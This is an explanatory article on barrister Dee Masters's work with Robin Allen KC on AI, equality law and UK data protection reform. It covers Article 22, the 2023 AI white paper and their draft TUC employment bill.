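# Dee Masters on UK AI regulation, data protection reform and the EU AI Act

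## Who Dee Masters is and the law behind the debate

Dee Masters is a British barrister who specialises in employment and discrimination law, and in how that law applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2018 she has worked on the subject with Robin Allen KC, a senior barrister at the same London chambers. They have written legal opinions, articles and draft legislation on the use of software in decisions about people. They think equality law already covers discriminatory algorithms, though the people harmed may struggle to find out how the algorithms work. Much of their criticism since 2021 concerns the UK government's plan to loosen data protection law and its decision to regulate AI through principles without legal force.

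### Career and joint work

Masters qualified in 2004 and has led the employment group at Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, since 2016, according to the chambers' own profile, *Dee Masters*. She still held that post in July 2026. Her early cases were about equal pay, many of them for low-paid women in the National Health Service. In 2012 she appeared with Allen in *Seldon*, the first case in which the Supreme Court considered direct age discrimination. She acts for both employers and employees.

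Allen is a former head of Cloisters. He and Masters set up the AI Law Consultancy in 2018, according to *Robin Allen KC*, a profile in Counsel, the Bar's magazine. In 2020 they wrote a report on AI for Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, and then trained UK regulators on algorithmic discrimination for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the UK belongs. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, published their opinion on AI at work in 2021 and later commissioned a draft bill from them. They have also advised a government department and the office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Masters sometimes speaks alone, as she did on efficiency and regulatory risk at a legal technology conference that Cloisters (2025) announced, but nearly all the written arguments are joint work with Allen.

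Several of these texts are legal opinions, in which a barrister answers a client's question in writing by explaining how she thinks the law applies to the facts she has. An opinion is not binding, and no opposing lawyer has argued the other side or judge heard evidence. The client chooses the question and usually decides whether to publish the answer, so an unwelcome opinion may well go unpublished. That matters here because the TUC campaigns for workers' rights, and other commissions came from bodies with their own interest in the result.

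In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), Allen, Masters and Joshua Jackson of Doughty Street Chambers advised Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, on two AI tools the Home Office uses in asylum cases. One summarises applicants' interviews; the other searches and summarises information about their home countries. The barristers had only public information, including the results of a pilot in which 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate. They concluded that the failure to tell applicants about the tools was likely to be unlawful. Open Rights Group said in *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* that the opinion opened the way to legal challenges. It later reported that the Home Office had still rolled out the interview tool in April 2026, a month after publication.

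The advice may have disappointed the client on two points. The barristers thought it unlikely that the Home Office had a legal duty to follow the government's AI guidance as a whole, and they accepted that officials who used the summaries but still read all the original material would not be acting irrationally. Concessions like these are a reason to take the opinions seriously as legal analysis, even though they were written for one side.

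### Equality law, applied to one recruitment tool

Suppose an employer uses software to score video interviews that applicants record at home. The software measures word choice, tone of voice and facial movement, compares the results with those of people already doing the job, and passes the highest scorers to a human recruiter. Allen and Masters discussed a product of this kind, from the American company HireVue, in the Discrimination Law Association's *Briefings 961-972* (2021).

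Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, race, disability or age. If software deducts points from an applicant because she is a woman, that is direct discrimination, and the employer cannot justify it with a good business reason. Age is the main exception to this rule. Allen and Masters cite a scoring system at Austria's public employment service that gave negative weight to women, disabled people and anyone over 30. It also marked down women with children, but not men with children.

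Indirect discrimination is the more likely problem with the interview software. Section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 applies to any "provision, criterion or practice", a deliberately wide phrase that takes in rules, policies and ways of working. A claim goes through four steps:

1. The employer applies the same practice to everyone. Here the practice is the scoring algorithm, and Allen and Masters would count the data behind it as a possible second one.
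2. The practice puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Deafness or a stroke can alter speech and facial expression, so the software may give people with these disabilities lower scores for reasons unconnected with the job.
3. The individual applicant suffers that disadvantage herself.
4. The employer fails to justify the practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

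The last step, justification, often decides the case. Recruiting remotely during a pandemic is a legitimate aim, but the software must also be a proportionate way to do it. That depends on how well it picks good workers and whether the employer could have used something less harmful. Allen and Masters expected many employers to struggle here, because research from the AI Now Institute in New York had found little evidence linking facial features or tone of voice to competence. The consumer goods company Unilever credited machine learning with saving 70,000 hours of interviewing, but the Act has no exception for useful systems. Still, the Court of Appeal ruled in *Heskett*, reported in the same issue of the Discrimination Law Association's journal, that cost can justify discrimination when combined with another factor, though not alone.

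A disabled applicant can also ask for a reasonable adjustment, such as an interview with a trained human. An employer who bought the software gains little by blaming the supplier because, as Allen and Masters point out, the Act's defence for employers covers the acts of employees but not those of agents.

If the employer is a city council, it also falls under the public sector equality duty in section 149. When it decides to use the software, it must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, which in practice means finding out how the tool affects different groups and considering those effects. The Court of Appeal confirmed in *Bridges*, a 2020 case on police facial recognition, that the duty requires a proper process, not a particular result. A council that ignores the effects therefore breaches the duty even if the software turns out to be harmless. If it studies them properly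 and then buys the software, it may comply with section 149 and still lose a discrimination claim under section 19.

### How a system discriminates when nobody means it to

None of the four steps in section 19 depends on what the employer intended, and the statutory *Employment code of practice* treats the intention behind a practice as irrelevant. This suits machine learning, where there may be no intention behind a practice.

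The programmers of the interview software supply recordings of past interviews and a measure of how each person turned out, rather than defining a good answer themselves. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match those results as closely as possible. If "turned out well" means that managers hired and promoted the person, the model is predicting the managers' choices. If those managers favoured confident young men, a model that predicts their choices accurately will too, and making it more accurate by that measure will not correct the bias.

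Deleting sex and race from the data only partly helps, because other facts can act as proxies for them. A career gap can indicate maternity leave. Allen and Masters mention a tool that Durham police used to predict reoffending, which considered postcode, a possible proxy for race. Unrepresentative data causes a separate problem. If the training recordings include hardly anyone who has had a stroke, the model has few examples of how such a person sounds when answering well.

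Discrimination by an algorithm is hard to prove. The Durham tool had over 4.2 million decision points, and a job applicant rejected by email cannot see how they were scored. Lawyers call this the "black box" problem. Equality law offers some help, because a claimant need only prove facts from which a court could infer discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. Allen and Masters argue that secrecy can itself support that inference, relying on *Danfoss*, a 1989 European ruling that an opaque pay system can do so. The extension is reasonable, but *Danfoss* concerned pay, and a claimant would still want some evidence of unequal results. A single job applicant does not have the data to show this, but outsiders can occasionally collect it. ProPublica journalists compared 7,000 risk scores from an American criminal justice tool and found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as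 future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants.

### The 2019 opinion on automated government decisions

Allen and Masters had already applied this reasoning to government systems. In 2019 The Legal Education Foundation, a charity that wanted more technical legal analysis of automated decisions, asked them whether such systems complied with equality law, and they looked at two of them.

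The first was the EU Settlement Scheme, which let European nationals secure their right to stay in the UK after Brexit. Full "settled status" ordinarily required five years' continuous residence. The Home Office checked this with an automated search of tax and benefits records, using the applicant's national insurance number. The search left out Child Benefit and Child Tax Credit. The vast majority of Child Benefit recipients are women, so a mother with few other official records might wrongly appear to have been out of the country.

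Allen and Masters applied section 19 to this in *Government automated-decision making*, a summary of their opinion. They considered the algorithm a practice, and the choice of data probably another. Both applied equally to men and women, but women were more likely to suffer from the missing records. Making decisions quickly was a legitimate aim, but leaving out relevant data for no good reason was arguably not a proportionate way to achieve it. They concluded that the scheme "could very well" lead to indirect sex discrimination.

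The second step is the least certain. Allen and Masters inferred the disadvantage from the records that the search omitted, and their summary gives no figures showing that the Home Office wrongly turned down more women than men. A case worker also took part, and the government had not fully explained how much that person could correct. The argument gave the Home Office good reason to explain the omission and check its results by sex, but it fell some way short of proving a breach.

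Their other example was risk-based verification, which the Department for Work and Pensions had allowed local councils to adopt since 2012. A council gives each claim for housing or council tax benefit a fraud risk rating and scrutinises claims with high ratings more closely. Some councils produced the ratings with algorithms whose workings they did not publish. Allen and Masters described the council equality assessments they had seen as "very superficial", and noted public data suggesting that such schemes could rate high numbers of women as likely fraudsters. They argued that, given some evidence of discrimination and a complete lack of transparency, the council should have to prove that its system was fair. They doubted that councils could easily justify the practice, since there was evidence that it did not identify fraud very accurately. They also saw a possible breach of data protection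 law where no human took part.

They concluded overall that there was a "very real possibility" that automated government decisions were breaching equality law. That wording fits the evidence. They also predicted that such claims would be fought in the courts for decades.

An early ruling went against their view of justification. During the pandemic the Treasury paid self-employed people a grant based on their average profits over three tax years. The formula was fixed, used no machine learning and gave less to women whose profits had dropped during maternity leave. One claimant received £1,119 a month and estimated that she would have received about £3,996 without the leave. In 2021 the High Court held, in a claim under the European Convention on Human Rights, that any discrimination in the scheme was justified because a simple automated scheme was quick and cheap, and it reduced the risk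 of fraud by letting officials check claims against records they already held.

In *Just because it is quicker to use a machine*, Masters and Allen objected that the Treasury had already created a route with some manual checks for new parents who failed the scheme's eligibility test, and could have done something similar for the size of the grant. They also thought it circular to excuse the disadvantage by citing the lack of maternity data, because that lack had helped to cause it. Their first point is strong, though it does not fully answer the worry about fraud. They accepted that the ruling might be a one-off response to an emergency. The claimants also lost on the public sector equality duty, because the Treasury had considered the effect on women returning from maternity leave. Masters and Allen concluded that "a sharper stick is required".

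### Outline of dates

Parliament and the European institutions were meanwhile working on new rules:

- September 2021: the UK government opens a consultation on data protection reform, *Data: a new direction*. Allen and Masters, in *Reform UK Data Protection Law may lead to discrimination*, criticise its treatment of fairness that November.
- July 2022 and March 2023: ministers introduce two successive Data Protection and Digital Information Bills. Neither becomes law.
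- March 2023: the government publishes its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.
- April 2024: the TUC publishes the draft employment bill by Allen, Masters and colleagues.
- August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force, with its duties due to apply in stages.
- September 2024: the UK signs the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. It had not ratified the treaty by February 2026.
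- June 2025: the Data (Use and Access) Act becomes law. From February 2026 its new Articles 22A to 22D replace Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the provision that restricted significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

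## Data protection reform: outcome fairness, discrimination and Article 22

Equality law forbids discriminatory decisions. Data protection law applies earlier, because software that scores people has to use their personal data, and the UK GDPR (the general data protection law the UK kept from the EU after Brexit) requires organisations to use that data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". In 2021 ministers asked what "fairly" should mean when a computer helps to make a decision, and whether the law should keep restricting decisions that no human makes. Allen and Masters answered the question about fairness in a formal opinion that November. They had set out their main views on automated decisions in two earlier texts.

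### What ministers meant by outcome fairness

Chapter 1.5 of the UK government's *Data: a new direction* (2021) complained that the meaning of fairness in data protection law was vague. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had started to read the fairness principle broadly, so that AI processing which led to unjust discrimination would breach it. Yet the ICO declined to give guidance on the Equality Act, and it had taken enforcement action only over the use of data and the procedure for decisions. Ministers feared that an organisation might have to satisfy several regulators with different ideas of fairness.

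They sorted fairness into three kinds: fair use of data, fair procedure and "outcome fairness". They described outcome fairness as "fair outcomes of decisions, e.g. equal outcomes for different demographic groups", and beside it, as the current law on the subject, they listed direct and indirect discrimination under the Equality Act. They also conceded that many definitions of outcome fairness exist and that many of them are incompatible. An explanatory box set out four statistical versions:

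- Demographic parity: every group gets the good outcome at the same rate.
- Conditional demographic parity: the rates match after allowing for factors that count as legitimate, such as age in car insurance.
- Equalised odds: a qualified person has the same chance of success whatever their group, and so does an unqualified person.
- Calibration: the system's predictions are equally reliable for each group.

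The government did not propose to write any of these into law. It doubted that data protection law was the right place to define outcome fairness, and thought other laws and regulators might be better suited to assessing outcomes.

### "Simply wrong in law"

The Legal Education Foundation asked Allen and Masters to analyse the proposals so that other organisations could draw on their work before the consultation closed on 19 November. In an opinion dated 5 November 2021, they accused the government of conflating outcome fairness with non-discrimination in a way that was "simply wrong in law". They warned that organisations would be "lulled into a false belief that they are acting lawfully" while breaching the Equality Act.

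They made the point with a recruitment example, which the legal charity Public Law Project quoted in its response, *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's consultation* (2021). A tool must pick 10 candidates from 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 are men and 700 are women. Demographic parity requires the same success rate for both sexes. With 10 places, that rate is 1%, which gives 3 men and 7 women. Suppose the ten most suitable applicants are 8 women and 2 men. To achieve demographic parity, the employer has to drop one of the eight women and choose a man who ranked below her.

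She has lost her place because she is a woman, which is direct discrimination under section 13 of the Equality Act. The employer cannot defend it by pointing to the balanced result. The Act lets an employer prefer someone from an under-represented group as a tie-break between equally qualified candidates, but here the woman was the better candidate.

Even if the tool is unbiased and suitability has nothing to do with sex, the number of women in the top ten varies by chance, and the chance of exactly seven is only about 27%. An employer who insisted on three men and seven women would therefore displace a better candidate, sometimes a woman and sometimes a man, in nearly three out of four rounds of recruitment. A tool can also select three men and seven women while marking down every applicant with a speech impairment, which a parity check by sex would not reveal.

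Allen and Masters were right that equal outcomes and non-discrimination are different. Their claim that the government had confused the two is more debatable. Ministers offered equal outcomes as an example, called their table illustrative, and also listed parts of the Equality Act under fair procedure. A lawyer who read the whole chapter would probably not conclude that quotas were compulsory or safe. The opinion is most convincing as a warning that a software buyer who read only the table might draw that conclusion.

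Group results also matter more to discrimination law than the example alone suggests. An indirect discrimination claim depends on proving group disadvantage, and the obvious way to do that is to compare success rates. Allen and Masters's 2019 argument about the EU Settlement Scheme was weaker because it lacked such figures. It is useful to distinguish between using group results as evidence and using them as a target. An employer who finds that women do badly can look for the cause and remove, say, a penalty for career gaps that does not predict good work. The results may then even out without anyone using sex to rank candidates.

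The public sector equality duty gives public bodies a further reason to look at results. Public Law Project argued that the duty "encompasses" outcome fairness, because the Court of Appeal in *Bridges* expected the police to do everything reasonable to ensure that their facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. This argument slightly overstates the duty, which is about process. The bias was also a difference in accuracy, as there was evidence that such software can be worse at recognising women and people from ethnic minorities. Correcting that difference does not require the police to stop equal numbers from each group.

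Later work has moved towards Allen and Masters's position. The ICO's guidance, *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, treats fairness in data protection law as including non-discrimination and as broader than how benefits are distributed within a group. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) compares the usual statistical measures with UK discrimination law and proposes a way to develop systems starting from the legal principles.

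### The six recommendations

Allen and Masters also asked the government to change the law and the support around it. They wanted it to:

1. state expressly in data protection law that processing which leads to discrimination is unlawful;
2. stop equating outcome fairness with equality;
3. produce comprehensive statutory guidance on how data processing can discriminate;
4. make plain that organisations may process data to check for discrimination, must do so, and must publish the results;
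5. ensure that people receive meaningful, personalised information when an organisation uses their data to make decisions about them;
6. give judges the resources to deal with complaints about discriminatory processing.

The express ban was the main proposal. They had already proposed it in February 2021, and both Public Law Project and the TUC (2021) supported it in their responses. Discrimination is already unlawful and the UK GDPR already requires lawful processing, so the ban would mostly help with enforcement. It would give the ICO a firm basis for acting on discriminatory outcomes, which it had never done, and claimants would no longer have to argue that "fairly" covers the Equality Act.

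Ministers did not adopt the proposed ban. They responded to the consultation in June 2022 and introduced a bill the next month, but in June 2023 the TUC was still asking MPs to add the ban to that bill's successor. Automated decisions must still comply with the Equality Act. *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from LOTI, a technology body for London councils, confirms that equality law applies to them.

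The two sides were closest on checking for bias. In the consultation, the government had proposed listing bias monitoring as a legitimate interest, which organisations could pursue without first weighing it against the individual's interests. It had also proposed clarifying when they could use sensitive data to monitor bias. These changes would have allowed employers to check for bias, but Allen and Masters wanted to require them to check and to publish what they found. An employer who expects to find bias is unlikely to do so voluntarily.

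### Article 22 and what Masters thought of it

None of the six recommendations was to keep Article 22, which ministers were considering removing. The article protected people from any decision "based solely on automated processing" that had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* sets out three exceptions: the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, domestic law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented. An organisation relying on an exception had to tell people about the processing, let them ask for human intervention or challenge the decision, and check regularly that the system worked.

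Soon after the law took effect in 2018, Allen and Masters, in *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2*, called Article 22's prohibition "heavily qualified" and suspected that it would miss a significant number of algorithms. It did not apply, for example, if software monitored attendance but a manager decided whether to start proceedings. They thought the contract exception was a very significant limitation and the exception for legal authorisation was very wide. They also expected little from the duty to explain the logic of a decision, because the ICO seemed to accept a general account that would not help anyone prove discrimination. They were more hopeful about people's right to see their own data, which might reveal that a system was using something linked to sex, such as part-time work.

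Allen and Masters (2021) developed the criticism in *Technology Managing People*, a report for the TUC. They concluded that the exceptions were "insufficiently defined" and left workers uncertain of their rights. There was little case law, and they did not think workers should have to litigate to find out what the exceptions meant. They recommended statutory guidance and a right to human review of every "high risk" decision at work, with the chance to deal with a person face to face.

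They were wrong to say in the earlier article that Article 22 did not cover decisions with "any degree of human intervention". The ICO has required the human to have real influence over the decision, so a manager who merely approves the computer's answer does not take it outside the rule. They were also wrong to say in the TUC report that workers had no automatic right to human review where an employer relied on the employment contract. Article 22 gave workers that right, as the TUC's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023) explains.

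Evidence suggests that the provision had some force in practice. The prison and probation service told Public Law Project that it did not, and would not, use algorithms to replace human decisions with a significant impact on staff or prisoners. Drivers in the Netherlands relied on the EU version, together with their right to see their data, in a successful appeal over "robo-firing". The exams regulator Ofqual, however, argued that its 2020 grading algorithm was not solely automated because teachers had supplied some of the inputs, a reading of the provision that would exempt almost any system.

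### The case for replacing it

The government's diagnosis in 2021 was close to Masters's. It said that Article 22's key terms were unclear, that many important decisions fell outside it because a human played some superficial part, and that organisations could add token oversight to avoid it. But the government drew a different conclusion, and said it was considering a government taskforce's recommendation to remove Article 22 and allow automated decisions on the same legal grounds as other processing.

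Ministers' best argument was that human review might in future be impracticable or disproportionate at scale. The government's own Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had found that employers screening thousands of applicants did not know how to offer it. Uncertainty about whether Article 22 applied could also discourage useful systems. The NHS had to work this out before it used an algorithm to identify about 1.5 million people at high risk from Covid-19 and prioritise them for vaccination. It decided that GPs could review the results well enough to keep the system outside the rule.

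In that example, the law added legal work but apparently did not stop a vaccine programme. The government admitted that evidence of how organisations dealt with Article 22 was "slim". According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Data reform*, the ICO drew the opposite conclusion from the same confusion and suggested extending Article 22 to all automated decision-making, including systems that only assist a human.

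Ministers chose to relax Article 22 rather than remove it completely or extend it. They introduced the first Data Protection and Digital Information Bill on 18 July 2022 and withdrew it on 5 September, the day MPs were due to debate it. They introduced the second on 8 March 2023. Both bills would have replaced the general prohibition with permission subject to safeguards, and kept stricter rules for special category data (sensitive information such as health, ethnicity or religion). The second bill had not become law when the government changed in July 2024. The new government revived the approach in its own bill, and the technology trade body techUK offered meetings to discuss the legislation's potential benefits. That bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

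There is no known article or opinion by Masters devoted to either of the two earlier bills or to the 2025 Act's rules on automated decisions. Her known position is the one she and Allen took in 2021, and they included a right to human review in the bill they drafted for the TUC in 2024. The criticisms of the new rules discussed here come from other people.

### One rejected CV under the old and new rules

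Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Article 22A defines the decisions covered as those that have a legal or similarly significant effect and no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B restricts the use of special category data, Article 22C sets out the safeguards and Article 22D gives powers to ministers.

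Suppose a retailer receives 3,000 applications for 30 jobs. Software scores the CVs and emails a rejection to everyone below a certain mark, and nobody reads those CVs. One applicant loses marks for an eleven-month gap in her CV, when she was on maternity leave, and is rejected. The decision is solely automated, and it is significant because it ends her chance of the job. The ICO illustrated what Article 22 prohibited with a very similar case, in which an online aptitude test alone decided who got an interview.

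| | The software uses no special category data | The software uses special category data, such as a note about depression |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 22 (until 4 February 2026)** | The retailer needs one of the three exceptions: contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent. | The retailer needs an exception and, in addition, explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. |
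| **Articles 22A to 22D (since 5 February 2026)** | The retailer needs only an ordinary legal ground, such as its legitimate interests, and must provide the safeguards. | The retailer needs explicit consent, or a contract or legal authorisation combined with a substantial public interest. It must also provide the safeguards. |

Under the old rules, the retailer would have struggled to justify a fully automated decision on an ordinary CV. No law required it to automate, and consent from someone who needs a job is doubtful, as Allen and Masters pointed out about employees. The retailer could have argued that automation was "necessary" to enter into a contract. That argument is stronger for 3,000 applicants than for 30, but it was never certain to succeed, so a careful employer would have had a person review the rejections.

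The retailer can now automate the decision, but it must tell the applicant about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to look again. The main change is that the applicant has to object after her rejection, whereas before the employer had to justify automating the decision at all. An applicant who has already moved on to the next vacancy may not bother. LOTI thinks the duty to explain a decision's logic clearly may hold back widespread use of the new freedom.

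The law has changed much less for special category data, but that category doesn't include sex or age, which are protected characteristics under the Equality Act. It doesn't include a gap in a CV either, so the applicant who took maternity leave falls under the more permissive rule. She can still claim indirect sex discrimination if she can find out that the software penalised gaps. If the gap had been due to illness, which rule applied would depend largely on whether the software used information about her health or only counted the months.

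Sinclair, a research fellow at Public Law Project, made a related objection to the 2023 bill in the Law Gazette. The Dutch welfare fraud system SyRI used ordinary information such as annual water consumption and still led to false accusations, and the 2020 exam algorithm affected students across the country without using any special category data. Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* applies the same reasoning to the 2024 bill, the Act's immediate predecessor, arguing that the harm a decision can do does not depend on the type of data behind it. This is the most persuasive criticism of the new scheme, since the old rule, although badly defined, at least depended on the effect of the decision.

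One clear improvement is that the legislation itself now requires "meaningful" human involvement, a requirement that previously rested on guidance. This makes it harder for a retailer to escape the rules by having a recruiter approve 2,900 decisions without reviewing them. But Article 22D lets ministers make regulations that define what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, or as a similarly significant effect. Sinclair had warned that the same powers in the 2023 bill would let a minister deem a decision to have had human involvement although nobody actively reviewed it, or declare that an algorithm for exam grades has no significant effect. Ministers could equally use the powers to tighten the rules. Either way, Parliament has less control over regulations than over a bill, because it can normally only accept or reject them as a whole.

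For now the ICO has to work out much of the detail, and it opened a consultation on revised guidance on 31 March 2026. Erskine-Fox describes its approach as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". That is very different from the wider Article 22 the ICO asked for in 2021, but a regulator has to apply the law that Parliament passed. While the bill was going through Parliament, the law firm Freshfields noted that British employers cannot use the new freedom for decisions involving data covered by EU law. A retailer recruiting in both London and Dublin may therefore need a person to read the Irish CVs.

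## The 2023 white paper: principles without legal force, and a draft bill in reply

On 29 March 2023, three weeks after introducing the second data protection bill, the government published its plans for regulating AI as a whole. It chose to have existing regulators apply five new principles under their existing powers rather than legislate. Allen and Masters doubted that regulators could do this without a change in the law, and in 2024 they drafted their own bill for AI in the workplace.

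### Five principles for existing regulators

The white paper is DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), DSIT being the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its five principles are:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably and securely, and organisations should keep checking them for risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and understand how it reaches decisions, to a degree that suits the risk.
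- **Fairness:** AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to challenge harmful decisions where appropriate.

Ministers wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, since a chatbot that handles queries for a clothes shop is less dangerous than a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis. They rejected a new AI regulator, which they thought would conflict with existing ones. They planned a central government team to monitor risks and coordinate. They warned that "rigid and onerous" legislation could hold back innovation.

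The white paper illustrated the plan with an imaginary firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists candidates from their application forms. The government would encourage the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, to write joint guidance with the ICO and others. The guidance might cover how to check for bias, what information to provide and how to handle complaints. The firm would follow it and so use its software responsibly. But the plan did not oblige the regulators to write the guidance or the firm to follow it. Ministers accepted that the plan would create no new rights or routes to redress for the time being.

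### Why regulators might be unable to use them

Allen and Masters criticised the plan in an article on AI at work in the Discrimination Law Association's *Briefings* (2024). Their objection takes up only a few sentences, and its starting point is a rule of public law that they leave mostly unstated:

1. A regulator has only the powers that statute gives it. If it fines a company or issues an order without such a power, a court can overturn the decision.
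2. The five principles are not in a statute, and the government did not intend to put them in one at that stage.
3. Therefore "no regulator can apply these principles" to its decisions unless they already fall within its statutory powers.

This is correct, but the qualification at the end is important. Regulators have discretion over which complaints to investigate first and what guidance to write. Government policy can properly influence those choices, but it cannot create a new ground for a penalty. Ministers did not really dispute this. They had asked regulators to apply the principles within their existing remits, and DSIT acknowledged that some regulators feared they lacked the statutory basis to consider them. Allen and Masters noticed that other regulators seemed unconcerned. How much the objection matters therefore depends on how far existing law already covers each principle.

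Existing law largely covers the fairness principle, which the white paper defines partly as compliance with the Equality Act, the Human Rights Act and data protection law. If Good AI Recruitment's software marks down disabled applicants without justification, the EHRC can act under equality law without relying on the principle. The white paper also treats discrimination more clearly than the 2021 consultation did with "outcome fairness", which Allen and Masters had attacked.

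The principle goes further than the law in one respect, because ministers also wanted important decisions not to be "arbitrary". Suppose the software rejects everyone who used a particular font. If font choice has no connection with any protected characteristic, a rejected applicant has no discrimination claim and the EHRC has no breach to pursue. The ICO might call the rejection an unfair use of personal data, but that would depend on data protection law, not the white paper.

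Explainability has much less law behind it. People have a right to see their own data, and an organisation owes them some explanation of a solely automated decision. But if a recruiter looks at the software's score and then turns the applicant down, there is no general duty to explain how the software reached that score. The white paper envisages people getting enough information to enforce their rights, yet no regulator can enforce that principle as such if an applicant asks for the information and is refused. She may then be unable to tell whether she has a discrimination claim, so the lack of explanation also weakens the part of fairness that is already law.

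Public bodies may owe people more under existing law. In their 2026 opinion, Masters and her colleagues concluded that the Home Office probably had a duty to tell asylum applicants about its tools, and they based that duty on existing law rather than the government's AI guidance. This is consistent with the 2024 argument that enforceable transparency obligations come from outside the policy document.

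### The 2006 Act and the missing equality regulator

Allen and Masters thought Parliament would probably have to amend the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 for the principles to underpin regulation. That Act already requires many regulators to have regard to general standards of good regulation, such as acting proportionately and consistently. It is also the basis for the Regulators' Code, which ministers had said they might update if they found gaps. Allen and Masters did not specify the amendment, but the obvious one would add the AI principles to the existing standards.

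It would be a neat way to reach many regulators at once, but it would only partly solve the problem they had identified. A duty to have regard to something affects what a regulator must consider. It does not by itself let the regulator order anyone to do anything. The EHRC would have to think about explainability when planning its work, but it still could not make a retailer explain why it rejected a job application.

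Allen and Masters also regretted that the EHRC was not a member of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority. They considered the EHRC and the ICO the two main regulators for AI. The forum was setting up an advice service for businesses launching AI products, and a company with a new recruitment tool could have used the service without hearing from the equality regulator.

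This criticism of the arrangements is fair but less important than the point about powers. The forum did speak to the EHRC, as Allen and Masters acknowledged, and joining it would not have given the EHRC new powers over employers.

### The government's replies

The government had answered many of these points a month before the article appeared, in its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). The consultation had received 409 written responses. Most of those who addressed the question thought a statutory duty to have regard to the principles would strengthen regulators' mandates, and around a third wanted further legal measures, with many suggesting wider powers for regulators. Most also thought the existing routes to redress were inadequate.

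Ministers' main defence was that AI was changing quickly and they could revise a policy more easily than an Act. That is a good reason to keep detailed technical rules out of statute, but a weaker reason to delay the duty on regulators, because the white paper had recommended that duty as a way to preserve regulators' discretion. Under it, a regulator could consider a principle and still decide that its sector needed no action.

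Ministers also offered £10 million to help regulators develop skills and tools. The government had asked 14 regulators, including the EHRC, to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024. Split equally, the money would have given each of them about £700,000, which could pay for a small technical team for a few years. Regulators did need expertise, as several had said, but they also needed legal powers to act against an algorithm, and ministers promised only to review gaps in those powers.

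The government became a little more cautious about the duty. In 2023 it expected to introduce the duty when Parliament had time, unless monitoring showed that this was unnecessary. In 2024 it still expected to do so, but would first evaluate whether the duty was "necessary and effective" and would not rush.

Ministers' largest concession was that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country" once governments understood the risks better. However, the binding rules they sketched were for the few companies developing the most capable general-purpose models. For people at work, they relied on existing employment law and its specialist tribunals, and promised new guidance on AI in recruitment. Tribunals do protect workers who know enough to bring a claim, and the TUC draft bill was largely an attempt to help the rest.

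### What the TUC bill would do

The TUC set up a taskforce in September 2023 and commissioned Allen and Masters to write the bill, with help from their Cloisters colleagues Grace Corby and Jon Cook. The taskforce's advisory committee included unions, academics, politicians, techUK and the professional body for human resources staff, though its members did not necessarily endorse every clause. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024) has 52 sections and detailed notes with worked examples.

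Most of the bill depends on the idea of a high-risk decision. This is a decision by an employer about an employee, worker or jobseeker that an AI system takes or supports, and that could have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The test of legal or similarly significant effects comes from Article 22, but the bill is much wider than that article because it includes decisions that AI only supports, even if a manager makes the final choice. The bill presumes that decisions about recruitment, pay, working hours, discipline and dismissal, among others, are high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise.

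The notes give examples near the boundary. A supermarket's system that predicts customer numbers and sets shift times is covered, even if it uses no data about staff. A bottle factory's system that decides how many bottles to make is not covered, provided it does not affect anyone's shifts. Filtering a spreadsheet is not covered either.

An employer that wanted to use AI for high-risk decisions would have to:

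- assess the risks in writing before starting, and again at least every 12 months, including the effect on groups with protected characteristics and how often human reviewers had changed the system's decisions;
- share the assessment with affected staff and discuss their concerns at least a month before starting;
- consult the recognised trade union, or elected representatives where there is none, over the same period and "with a view to reaching agreement";
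- keep a register of its systems that staff and jobseekers can read.

The union consultation follows the model of redundancy law. A union could question the employer's risk assessment but would have no veto. Separately, it could ask for the data about its members that the employer's AI systems use, normally in anonymised form.

The bill would also ban high-risk decisions that use emotion recognition to someone's detriment, and would make a dismissal automatically unfair if its main reason was unfair reliance on a high-risk AI decision.

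Section 41 of the draft bill would also require regulators to apply the white paper's five principles, and a sixth on equality, to AI in employment. It covers the regulators listed in an order made under the 2006 Act, which the March article proposed to amend. They could demand employers' risk assessments and registers, and failing to comply without a reasonable excuse would be a criminal offence. This is stronger than a duty to have regard to the principles, because it gives regulators the power to obtain information.

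### Explanations, human review and the audit defence

Under the bill, the applicant whom the retailer's software marked down for a gap in her CV during maternity leave could request a written explanation of how the decision affected her personally. She would have three months from learning of the decision to do so, and six months to request a human reconsideration. The retailer would have 28 days to respond to each request, and the reviewer would need suitable training and the power to change the result. These rights would apply even if a recruiter had approved the original rejection, so they go further than the safeguards in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

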